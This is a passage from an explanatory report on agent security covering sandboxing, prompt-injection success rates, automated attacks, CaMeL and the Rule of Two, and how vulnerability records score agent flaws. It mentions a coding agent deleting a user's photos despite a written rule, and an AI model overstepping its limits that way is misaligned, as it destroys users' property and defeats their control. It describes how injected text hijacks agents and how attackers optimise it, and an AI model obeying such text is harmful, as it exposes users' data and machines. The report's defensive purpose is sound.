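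Argus also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. On GPT-5.1, it stopped only 6.7% of attacks whose instructions were part of the request. It would probably not have helped in Anthropic's February test, because the pasted prompt named both the credentials and their destination. A fixed rule that hides credentials would have worked there, so task-based permissions are best used to supplement fixed limits.

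Attaching Argus to an agent took 21.2 milliseconds on average. Kashyap and colleagues call the overall overhead negligible, but they did not report how long commands wait while the model reviews them, and that wait could be much longer. Argus runs only on Linux, follows a single agent and its commands, and cannot yet protect browser agents or groups of agents that work together.

### What confinement costs

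Sandboxes can make agents more convenient as well as safer, because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but fewer prompts may still help security. Anthropic later reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. They might read prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them, although Anthropic has not published evidence that they do.

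The main drawback is that some ordinary tools stop working. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker (a program for running containers) and most database clients fail, and Git fails on macOS when it connects over SSH. Users can exempt a tool, but it then runs with their full access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected complaints about coding agents, including one that Codex's sandbox crashed on some Linux systems and forced people to turn it off entirely. These complaints don't establish how often sandboxes fail.

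Written instructions are a poor substitute for confinement. Another user in the same collection reported that Codex had deleted personal photos on a different drive, even though a rule in AGENTS.md limited deletions to the project.

Virtual machines also have drawbacks. Early versions of Cowork ran the whole agent inside one, so the product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and left only its code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

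These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the code comes from a stranger. A developer working on their own project may be safe enough with a command sandbox, hidden credentials and a short list of approved sites. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in its own use of Codex. It requires the sandbox, permits the sites it expects Codex to need, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

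## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

A sandbox takes effect only after the model has chosen a command, so developers also try to keep hostile text from influencing that choice. They can train and equip the model to resist such text, or design the agent so that it cannot take certain actions even if the text completely misleads the model.

### Training, marking and filtering

During training, developers reward the model for following the more authoritative source when instructions conflict. Researchers call this ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy. The harness can support it by marking outside text, or altering it in a recognisable way, before the model reads it, a technique called spotlighting. A classifier can also check the text for signs of an attack.

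Anthropic tested such safeguards in Claude for Chrome against a simulated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. It reports that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards barely helped, so knowing that a product has safeguards isn't enough to tell how well it resists attacks.

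Safeguards may also help less against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model. When the agent operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Success rates for 2026 models

The table adds figures from three later reports. Digital Applied (2026) covers the June system card for Claude Fable 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update from OpenAI. Gray Swan is a security company that runs attack benchmarks.

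| Model | Test | Attacker's effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
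| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hostile text received through tools | Average across attempts | 3.77% |

These tests differ too much to rank the models. Fable 5's coding result looks worse than Opus 4.6's, for example, but the two models probably faced different attacks, since the newer Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on Fable 5's test. Comparisons within one test are more useful. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

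OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, in which the hostile text arrives through a tool. Only indirect attacks count as prompt injection in the sense used here, and they succeed far more often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. A headline figure for "prompt injection" can therefore mislead if it doesn't specify which kind of attack was tested.

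The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but browser attacks may still work. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all of them about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

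### What automated attackers achieved

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents handling office work, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. In each setting, the study paired five ordinary tasks with four malicious goals, for 80 pairs in all. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the malicious action in the simulation, such as sending an email.

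The researchers compared two ways of generating attack text automatically. GCG uses the target model's internal workings to adjust the text piece by piece. TAP only needs to query the target. It has one model write candidate texts and another score the target's responses, then builds on the most promising candidates.

TAP did better than GCG despite having less information. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP's attacks succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with about 24% for GCG. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time with general-purpose attack texts and 4.5% with texts written for a particular pair. Texts that GCG had optimised on small models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time, so attackers could not simply prepare their texts on a free model.

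The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's own model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general-purpose texts instead of GPT-5, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A published rate can therefore understate the risk once attackers get a better model, even if the product stays the same. Some attacker models refused to help, and a few wrote an injection that explicitly warned the target not to trust the injection.

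GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and AgentDojo's settings don't involve running commands, so these rates measure unwanted emails and payments rather than RCE. *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes code execution among the attacker's goals. PromptArmor says the benchmark's attacks have succeeded on leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has recorded a success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

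### From a success rate to a risk

Suppose each hostile page an agent reads has a 0.001 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 such pages succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Bringing that below 1% would require a success rate of about 1 in 100,000 per page. Most pages an agent reads are harmless, so a single user may never encounter 1,000 hostile ones, but an attacker can easily publish that many and wait for many users' agents to read them.

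Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older figures for that model, with strong attacks succeeding 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Probably some scenarios were easy to attack and almost no attack worked in others, so repeated failures suggested that the next attempt would fail too.

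Hofer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They generated four attack texts for each test and tried each text six times. If every trial against GPT-5 had been independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one would have succeeded on about two-thirds of the pairs. Instead, at least one succeeded on about 14% of pairs with texts written for a particular pair and 30% with general-purpose texts.

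For a given average success rate, this clustering lowers the chance that an attacker succeeds at all, but makes multiple successes more likely once one attack works. In an extreme case, one attack text in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks a text at random and posts 1,000 copies then has a 0.1% chance of any success, compared with 63% if each copy had an independent 0.1% chance, but if the text works, all 1,000 copies succeed. In a popular product, an attack that gets past one user's agent will probably get past many others running the same model and harness.

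Other kinds of dependence raise the risk. Attackers can buy the same product, test attacks privately until one works, and publish only that one. The first malicious page a victim's agent reads may then be very likely to succeed, even if the average success rate in a benchmark is low. The effects of a single success can also persist. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hostile document that planted instructions in the ChatGPT app's saved memories, and the app then kept sending the user's conversations to an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up over several sessions.

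Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, for example by blocking a site after a classifier flags it. The real risk could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Some designs aim to prevent harm even when the model fails to notice an attack. The best known is CaMeL, the Google DeepMind research design that influenced Chrome's critic. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the sales report to the client named in yesterday's meeting notes, and someone outside the company can edit those notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

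1. **Plan from the request alone.** A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program to open the notes, find the client's address, fetch the report and email it to that address.
2. **Read in quarantine.** Another model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can make it give a wrong answer but cannot make it act.
3. **Label the data.** Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. The address, for example, carries a label showing that it came from the notes.
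4. **Check before acting.** Before sending the email, the software compares the labels with a policy, for example that only staff and known clients may receive sales reports. If an attacker has put their own address in the notes, the software blocks the email or asks the user.

The notes can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never receives them. They can still supply a false address, so CaMeL also needs the labels. Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control, and SOPGuard applies a similar idea to websites. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that because plans in CaMeL and a related design called FIDES are code, established methods of program analysis can check whether a plan matches the user's goal.

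CaMeL does not protect everything the user reads. A hostile document can still make its own summary false, because CaMeL's rules about where data may go allow the summary to be shown to the user.

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss in exchange for a strong guarantee, at least for office tasks of this kind. CaMeL did worse in the Argus researchers' later tests, in which agents ran real commands. GPT-5.1 completed about a fifth fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it, and nearly half of the attacks still got through.

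The tools probably explain much of the difference. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL assumes the agent has "semantically-meaningful tools", such as one that sends an email to a named recipient. Writing a policy for such a tool is easy. A tool that runs any command can read a file, delete it or contact a server, so a policy based only on which tool the agent called has very little information about what the call will do.

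Browser agents have a similar problem because a click can trigger many different actions. ceLLMate, another research design that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites, where the effect of a click becomes clear. Website developers have to explain what these requests do, and nobody has a reliable way to work out the right rules from a user's description of a task.

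### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL can still decide which abilities to combine. In June 2025, Simon Willison called the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it to the attacker. According to Cross, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak allowed this type of attack without the user doing anything.

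Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published that October, builds on Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

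| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read untrusted text, read private data and send data out | Dangerous | Needs supervision |
| Read untrusted text and change sensitive systems, but send nothing out | Not covered | Needs supervision |
| Read untrusted text and run commands on a machine with nothing sensitive | Not covered | Allowed |
| Read private data and run commands, but read no untrusted text | Not covered | Allowed |

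Willison's test is about data theft, so it doesn't cover an injected command that deletes a company's files without sending anything out. The Rule of Two does cover code execution, because running a command changes state. The difference is smaller for a coding agent on an ordinary laptop, which usually has private data and internet access and so meets Willison's conditions anyway.

The third row of the table, untrusted input combined with the ability to change state, is more contentious. Meta's original diagram marked this combination as safe. Willison objected that it could still cause harm, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". An attacker who runs code on a machine that holds nothing sensitive can still use it to attack other machines or tamper with whatever the agent is producing.

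Both tests also depend on the developer knowing what the agent can reach. Cline's maintainers might have thought that their triage agent had only two of Meta's properties, but the shared cache gave it a path to the third. The developer of Microsoft's hotel-finding agent would have considered its search function harmless, even though it provided a way to run Python.

Meta's rule applies to each session, so an agent can sometimes drop a property by starting a new session without the untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent that clears its context between tasks is safer but forgets what it has learned, so a user who asks a follow-up question may have to wait while the agent repeats the work.

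### When a project's instructions have to determine the action

These designs are hardest to apply when the user wants outside text to decide what the agent does, such as when a user asks a coding agent to set up an unfamiliar project by following the project's own instructions.

CaMeL's planning model can't list the commands in advance, because they appear only in the instructions. It could plan to run whatever commands the quarantined model finds there. But a policy that keeps untrusted text away from the command line would block the whole task, and a policy that allows it would let the project's author, or anyone who has altered the instructions, choose the commands. CaMeL could ask the user about each command, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous one through.

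Narrower tools help somewhat. If the planning model can only install the listed packages and run the tests, a malicious sentence in the instructions can't make it upload the user's files. But the installers and tests can still run untrusted code.

The Rule of Two and the lethal trifecta work better because nobody has to judge the instructions. The developer can let the agent run the setup on a separate machine with no private data and no access to company systems. A hostile project still achieves RCE there, but it can do much less damage. This stops working if the setup needs a database password or a private package, since the agent then needs all three of Meta's properties.

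Some defenders reply that most requests don't require untrusted text to determine an agent's actions. An agent can summarise an inbox or book a meeting without this, so a design that protects such tasks is valuable even if the agent has to refuse others. The AgentDojo results support this argument for office work. The argument is weaker for coding agents, because they routinely have to follow a project's own instructions.

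Christodorescu and colleagues' comparison with dynamic code loading suggests another reply. A website's developer can list the outside scripts that a page may load and have the browser reject any that have changed since approval. A project could similarly approve package sources and pin a reviewed version of the instructions. But Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that a website has an owner who decides what to include. An agent's user often gives a vague request and expects the agent to discover the rest, so there may be nobody to review the sources and instructions.

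A user who asks an agent to set up a project has authorised it to run the project's code, and would have run the same commands by hand. That request doesn't cover reading the user's SSH keys or logging in to the company's servers. As with AGENTS.md files, the project's text can reasonably guide the agent's work inside the project's own environment, but anything beyond that should require an instruction from the user.

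## What counts as a vulnerability: vendor threat models, identifiers and severity scores

Vendors and security researchers often disagree about how much a user has authorised an agent to do. If a vendor calls a flaw expected behaviour, the flaw usually gets no CVE number, so companies that patch from CVE lists may never hear of it.

### From a private report to a public record

More than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many of them are software vendors that number flaws in their own products. Anthropic received this authority on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). A vendor with this authority is the first to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability.

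CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in Semantic Kernel's search, shows how the process works when everyone agrees. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the official record in *CVE-2026-26030 (GCVE-0-2026-26030)* (2026).

1. GitHub, acting for Microsoft, accepted the flaw as a vulnerability and reserved a number on 9 February 2026.
2. On 19 February it published a record that names the product, the affected versions (those before 1.39.4), the CWE type and a CVSS score.
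3. CISA added its own assessment within a day, and Microsoft listed the flaw in its update catalogue in March.
4. Security scanners can now compare the version a company has installed with the versions in the record.

The last step only works if the flaw belongs to a particular product and some version of that product lacks it. The CVE programme's definition, quoted in VulDB's *Vulnerability*, refers to weaknesses "in a Product". NVD (2022) adds that fixing a vulnerability typically means changing code, or occasionally a specification. Prompt injection doesn't fit these conditions well, because every current model is susceptible to some degree and no version has eliminated the problem.

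The CVE programme's 2024 rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, had a test for flaws that arise when one product uses another's functionality. If there was a secure way to use it, each product that used it insecurely got its own CVE number. Otherwise, a single number covered them all. The programme has since revised its rules, but the test is still useful for thinking about agents. Developers do have a secure way to pass a model's output to Python, so Semantic Kernel's flaw would get its own number. Nobody has a fully secure way to let a model read strangers' text, so that problem would get a single number for the whole industry, which would not help anyone decide what to update.

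### What Anthropic called "working as designed"

Anthropic used the phrase "as designed" in a reply to the researcher Kevin Breen, but some August 2026 coverage linked it to Elad Meged's Black Hat talk on coding agents in build pipelines. The headline and summary of 송's Korean news article *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (2026) give that impression, although the article itself separates the two sets of findings. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), published the day after Meged's talk, reproduces Anthropic's reply to Breen.

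Anthropic patched the Black Hat findings and assigned a CVE to one of them. Meged says Anthropic had at first placed part of that research outside its threat model too, so the coverage was partly right. OpenAI reorganised the affected workflow but issued no CVE. According to 송, Novee said OpenAI maintained that its sandbox had behaved as documented.

Breen's report was one of several about project configuration that can start programs because the user once trusted the folder. Anthropic told Breen that the security boundary is the user's decision to trust the folder, which covers the project's configuration and anything the user later downloads into the folder, including other branches (parallel versions of the code). On this view, a malicious change to a project the user already trusts is outside the trust prompt's threat model.

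Anthropic gave the same response to the security company Adversa AI. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Anthropic distinguished this behaviour from CVE-2025-59536, in which Claude Code started programs before the user had answered. In Anthropic's view, the boundary is working as intended if the programs start after the user has answered.

Other vendors agree. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes similar reports that the security company sent in February 2026. Anthropic closed the one it received as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

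### Can one click cover future changes?

The vendors have a reasonable case. A coding agent has to run project code to be useful, and anyone who can change a project's agent settings can usually change its tests and build scripts too. The developer will probably run those anyway, so an extra prompt for one settings file would leave attackers other ways in. Teams can already catch malicious changes by reviewing code before accepting it. OpenAI also told Mindgard that asking users again after every change could tire them, especially if several tools did it.

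Breen's example is hard to answer on these terms. A maintainer downloads a stranger's proposed change and opens an agent to review it. Code review cannot protect the maintainer if the stranger's code runs before the review starts. Opening a file in an editor doesn't run it, and many developers would expect that opening an agent doesn't run the code either. They may trust a project without trusting every proposed branch.

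Adversa AI objects that users don't know what they are accepting. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and it offered an option to trust the folder with MCP turned off. In the version Adversa AI examined for its May 2026 report, the dialog no longer mentioned MCP.

| Product | Trust dialog mentioned MCP servers | Listed each server | Default answer |
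|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

Anthropic's reply to Breen compared its approach to Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code. The comparison is accurate but incomplete, because users must also confirm that they trust an MCP server when its configuration changes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard. Cursor treated a related problem as a vulnerability in 2025. Cursor tied approval to a server's name rather than the command the server ran, so the command could change without a new prompt. The flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 7.2, and Cursor fixed it within 13 days.

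Breen and Mindgard both propose that the agent record a fingerprint of the relevant files when the user trusts a folder, then ask again if the files change. Mindgard says Codex already computes such a fingerprint. Breen concedes that some users would click through the new prompt.

Anthropic's own evidence makes it harder for the company to defend a boundary that depends on a person's click. It made auto mode the default partly because its testers let most dangerous commands through. The same finding should lower expectations of Breen's remedy, but a prompt that appears only when executable settings change, and shows what changed, would be much rarer than the ones people learn to ignore. The researchers have the better argument, at least for strangers' branches.

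According to Anthropic's current security documentation, MCP servers defined in a project have their own approval prompt, though some sessions skip it. Anthropic also recommends running scripts in virtual machines and warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". The separate prompt addresses part of Adversa AI's complaint but doesn't settle how long an approval should last.

Anthropic has fixed related behaviour where nobody had made a trust decision, which is consistent with its stated rule. Tenable (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action could start MCP servers from an outsider's proposed change without approval, and Anthropic corrected this in version 1.0.78.

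### Does a report need a working injection?

OpenAI declined the University of Washington report on ChatGPT Atlas because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had given all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the paper was released.

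A vendor's demand for a complete attack is understandable. Cybersecurity Dive describes a large number of vulnerability reports, some completely inaccurate, and a reproducible attack is the quickest way to tell which are valid. Without such an attack, OpenAI could not tell whether the model's training would have stopped a realistic attempt.

On the other hand, Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that OpenAI has acknowledged that models cannot be perfectly protected against prompt injection. If some injections will always succeed, engineers can still fix the missing separation between websites, and they can do so without seeing the injection. Browser developers already reason this way. Chrome's CVE-2026-121033 was useful only to someone who had already taken over a renderer, but it still counted as a vulnerability. OpenAI could have treated Atlas's access to other sites' frames the same way.

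Microsoft had an easier decision with Semantic Kernel because its researchers could point to faulty code. But vendors can also assign CVEs to flaws that start with prompt injection when a specific control fails, as Amazon did with CVE-2026-18733. In that case, injected text got past the consent check on a command-line tool in versions of Strands Agents Tools before 0.8.0. Requiring a failed control is sensible because users can install a version that fixes it, but they can't act on a CVE for the general fact that a model can be misled.

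Bug bounties, which vendors pay for reports, follow different rules from CVEs. VibecodedThis reports in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid the researcher Aonan Guan for prompt-injection findings but assigned no CVEs and published no advisories. A payment shows that the vendor valued the report, but it doesn't alert the product's users.

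### Old weakness types and a new one

Most of the agent flaws that do receive numbers fit CWE types that existed before language models.

| Flaw | CWE type | Where the mistake was |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel search filter | CWE-94, code injection | Evaluating the model's text as Python |
| Semantic Kernel file download | CWE-22, path traversal | Not checking where the file would go |
| AutoGen Studio connection | CWE-306, missing authentication, and CWE-78, command injection | Accepting any caller and any program |
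| Strands Agents Tools | CWE-1427, unsafe input to a language model | The consent check on a command-line tool |
| Eclipse Theia | CWE-1427, unsafe input to a language model | Automatically loading a project's prompt files |

Experts can classify the same flaw differently. GitHub called the search filter flaw code injection, which describes how the attack worked. Microsoft filed it under CWE-749, the category for dangerous functions that developers leave exposed.

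MITRE's *CWE-1427* is the weakness type made for language models. It covers building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. It is a subtype of command injection, and its consequences are "entirely contextual", ranging from an offensive reply to remote code execution. MITRE notes that a different type may be needed when the hostile text comes from a third party, as in indirect prompt injection. This exception is awkward because most attacks on agents are indirect.

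The entry also gives doubtful advice. It rates removing "misleading or dangerous characters" from the input as highly effective, but an instruction in plain English may contain none.

GCVE's *CWE-1427* page listed only 19 vulnerabilities in August 2026. That count is a poor measure of how common agent flaws are, because a search for CWE-1427 would miss both Semantic Kernel flaws.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a September 2026 survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, compares the old and new problems more systematically. It takes ten risks for language-model applications from a list by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and matches them with older web weaknesses. It compares them by where the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes it, which boundary it crosses and what results.

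Singh and colleagues find that prompt injection has the same structure as SQL injection, code injection and cross-site scripting, because in each case the system treats data as instructions. But a traditional interpreter executes input according to its syntax, while a model responds probabilistically to meaning and context. The model may also compose the harmful output itself, so the attacker's input need not contain the code that runs. One risk on the list, misinformation, has no CWE equivalent.

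Their pairing of agents that have too much power with missing authorisation and missing authentication is less convincing. In Hossen's tests with consent screens, the agent was using the account holder's own session, so an ordinary authorisation check would have passed. The service needed to check whose wishes the agent was carrying out. The confused deputy, which Singh and colleagues also discuss, is a better description.

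### Working through the score for CVE-2026-26030

CVSS version 3.1 calculates a base score from eight fields. The table shows the official values for the Semantic Kernel search flaw and how a real agent might differ.

| Field | Official choice | Meaning | How an agent might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be remote | Rarely differs |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | The model may ignore the injected text |
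| Privileges required | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary account | The author of a hotel review needs no account on the agent's system |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to act | A user may have to ask a question that makes the agent read the review |
| Scope | Changed | Harm extends beyond the flawed component's own security authority | A container may confine it |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three fields) | High | The attacker could read, alter or disable almost anything affected | An isolated agent may have little to lose |

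The official record gives a score of 10, but CIRCL's page also includes NVD's copy, which gives 9.9 for the same choices. Microsoft's entry also gives 9.9. The scoring formula, which assigns each choice a fixed weight, confirms the lower score. The exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85, or about 3.1, and the impact part is about 6.0. When the scope changes, the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.9.

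The 10 is probably a clerical error. However, the flaw would also score 10 if the attacker needed no account, and Microsoft's entry is inconsistent about whether one is needed. Microsoft says in one FAQ answer that any authenticated attacker could exploit the flaw, and in another that an attacker could do so "without needing to sign in". Either can be true, depending on how a developer has built the application.

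In March, Microsoft also published a lower score of 8.6, which takes into account that a fix existed and that nobody had demonstrated an exploit. Microsoft's own demonstration in May would raise that score to 8.9. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" on its separate severity scale, one level below the top, although a CVSS score of 9.9 counts as critical.

### One flaw, many levels of risk

Applying the same formula to other plausible installations produces a wide range of scores for the same faulty code.

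| Installation | Changes from the official choices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A public application accepts filters from anyone | No account needed | 10.0 |
| An agent reads a hostile review when a user asks about hotels | No account needed, user must act | 9.6 |
| The same agent, with a model that usually resists injection | Also high complexity | 8.3 |
| The same agent and model in an isolated container with little in it | Also unchanged scope and low impacts | 5.0 |

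CVSS allows for some of this. The published base score isn't meant to describe every installation, and a company can use optional environmental fields to adjust it to its own systems. But companies often don't know what each agent can reach, and they need that information to fill in the fields.

The variable success of prompt injection is harder to represent because attack complexity can only be rated low or high. In the Argus tests, nearly every attack on undefended agents succeeded with one model, and fewer than a tenth succeeded with another. Switching models can therefore change the risk greatly without changing the software's version number or CVE record. GitLab lists Semantic Kernel's file-transfer flaw with the same eight choices and the same 9.9 score as the search flaw. Yet an attacker could exploit the search flaw in some applications by sending a filter directly, but had to mislead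 a model to misuse the file-transfer tool.

Published scores for the same flaw can also differ. Anthropic rated CVE-2026-54316, the Claude Code data leak from the Black Hat research, at 6.0 (medium). According to 송, NVD gave it 9.1 (critical). The two used different versions of CVSS, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a company that patches critical flaws first would fix this one sooner if it used NVD's rating.

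CISA has moved away from CVSS for deciding which flaws US federal agencies must patch first. SecurityWeek reports that CISA's new directive bases priority on whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether the affected system is publicly exposed. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust welcomed the change but said it overlooks the privileges an attacker can use after getting in. His criticism was about computer networks in general, but it applies especially well to agents.

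OWASP has proposed a scoring system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its drafts combine a CVSS score with ratings for features such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. The combined score would help distinguish an assistant that can only search hotels from one that can run commands. But a general rating for unpredictability is a poor substitute for measuring how often a particular attack works. Vendors could already publish that success rate in their advisories, along with the model version, the number of attempts and the agent's privileges during the test.

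## Agents, browsers and traditional software compared

Traditional RCE, browser exploitation and attacks through agents can all end with the attacker's code running under the victim's account. They differ in what the attacker needs to begin and in how much protection the victim has left after the first success. The last column of the table describes agents that can run commands.

| | Traditional RCE | Browser exploitation | Agent-mediated execution |
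|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Input that reaches a flawed program | A page that the victim's browser loads | Text, files or settings that the agent or its harness reads |
| Software defect needed | Yes | Yes, usually several | Not if the agent's tools can already do the damage |
| Reliability | Often high for command injection, lower for memory errors | Varies with the exploit | From almost never to almost always, depending on the model, harness and wording |
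| User involvement | Often none for a server | Visiting a page | Giving the agent a task, or none if the agent starts automatically |
| Privileges gained at once | Those of the flawed program | Those of one confined process | Usually those of the user |
| Isolation still in the way | Whatever the operator has put around the program | The renderer's sandbox and site isolation | Approval rules, and a sandbox if someone has turned one on |
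| Evidence left behind | Crashes, strange input in logs, unexpected programs | Crashes, programs started from the browser | Commands that may look normal, and the agent's own record of its steps |
| Does a patch end the problem? | Yes, for that flaw | Yes, once the user restarts the browser | Yes for a coding mistake, no for prompt injection itself |

Many of the other differences come from whether an attack needs a defect. To attack a server or a browser, someone has to find a mistake that the developers missed, and an update that fixes it protects everyone who installs it. An attacker can misuse an agent's tools without such a mistake, because running commands is part of the agent's job. But this attack depends more on circumstances, since the agent has to read the attacker's text, have a tool that can do damage, and act on what it has read.

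Memory exploits don't always work either. SecurityWeek reported on a 2025 exploit that escaped Chrome's sandbox in 70% to 80% of attempts and earned Google's highest reward. Success rates in tests of agents have varied much more, from 100% for Hossen's attacks to zero for Trajectory Labs' attacks on recent Claude models. Attackers can practice on their own copy of a browser or an agent. A browser exploit then keeps working on machines that still have the vulnerable version, but an AI company can change the model behind an agent without the user installing anything, so an attacker's text may suddenly stop working.

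The difference in privileges matters most in practice. An attacker who takes over only a browser's renderer can do very little. In April 2026 Google patched CVE-2026-5281, a flaw in Chrome's graphics code that attackers were already exploiting. According to the official description, quoted in The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day CVE-2026-5281 Under Active Exploitation* (2026), attackers could use the flaw only after compromising a renderer, so they presumably had another flaw as well. A command from an unconfined agent has the user's full access immediately. The access gained through traditional RCE varies, because a careful operator runs a server program under its own account with few rights, while a document viewer on a laptop usually has all the user's rights.

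### One hostile page, opened four ways

Suppose a developer searches for an error message and finds a page that an attacker wrote. The page contains a hostile script and a paragraph aimed at AI agents.

In an ordinary browser with no exploitable flaw, the script runs behind two sandboxes, one inside the JavaScript engine and one around the whole renderer. The browser process controls access to the developer's files, and site isolation keeps the page from accessing the developer's other websites. The text has no effect on the browser, and at most it could persuade the developer to do something unwise, as scam pages try to do.

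The script may get through these barriers one at a time if the browser has exploitable flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes an attack that the security company XBOW built in August. It ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a page. One flaw gave the attacker control of memory inside the JavaScript engine. A second let the attacker escape the engine's inner sandbox, and a third, in a crash handler that runs outside the renderer's sandbox, gave access to the machine. Within four weeks of XBOW finishing the attack, Google had fixed the two flaws that have CVE numbers. Chrome downloads security updates automatically, but they take effect only when the user relaunches the browser.

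In a patched agentic browser, the script is as confined as in an ordinary browser. But when the developer asks for a summary, the text reaches a model that may be able to read and act on other sites. The security of the developer's email then depends on the model's resistance to injection and on any checks the vendor has added, such as Chrome's critic, origin sets and confirmation prompts. The sandbox still protects the machine, unless the agent has a tool that can reach local files or programs.

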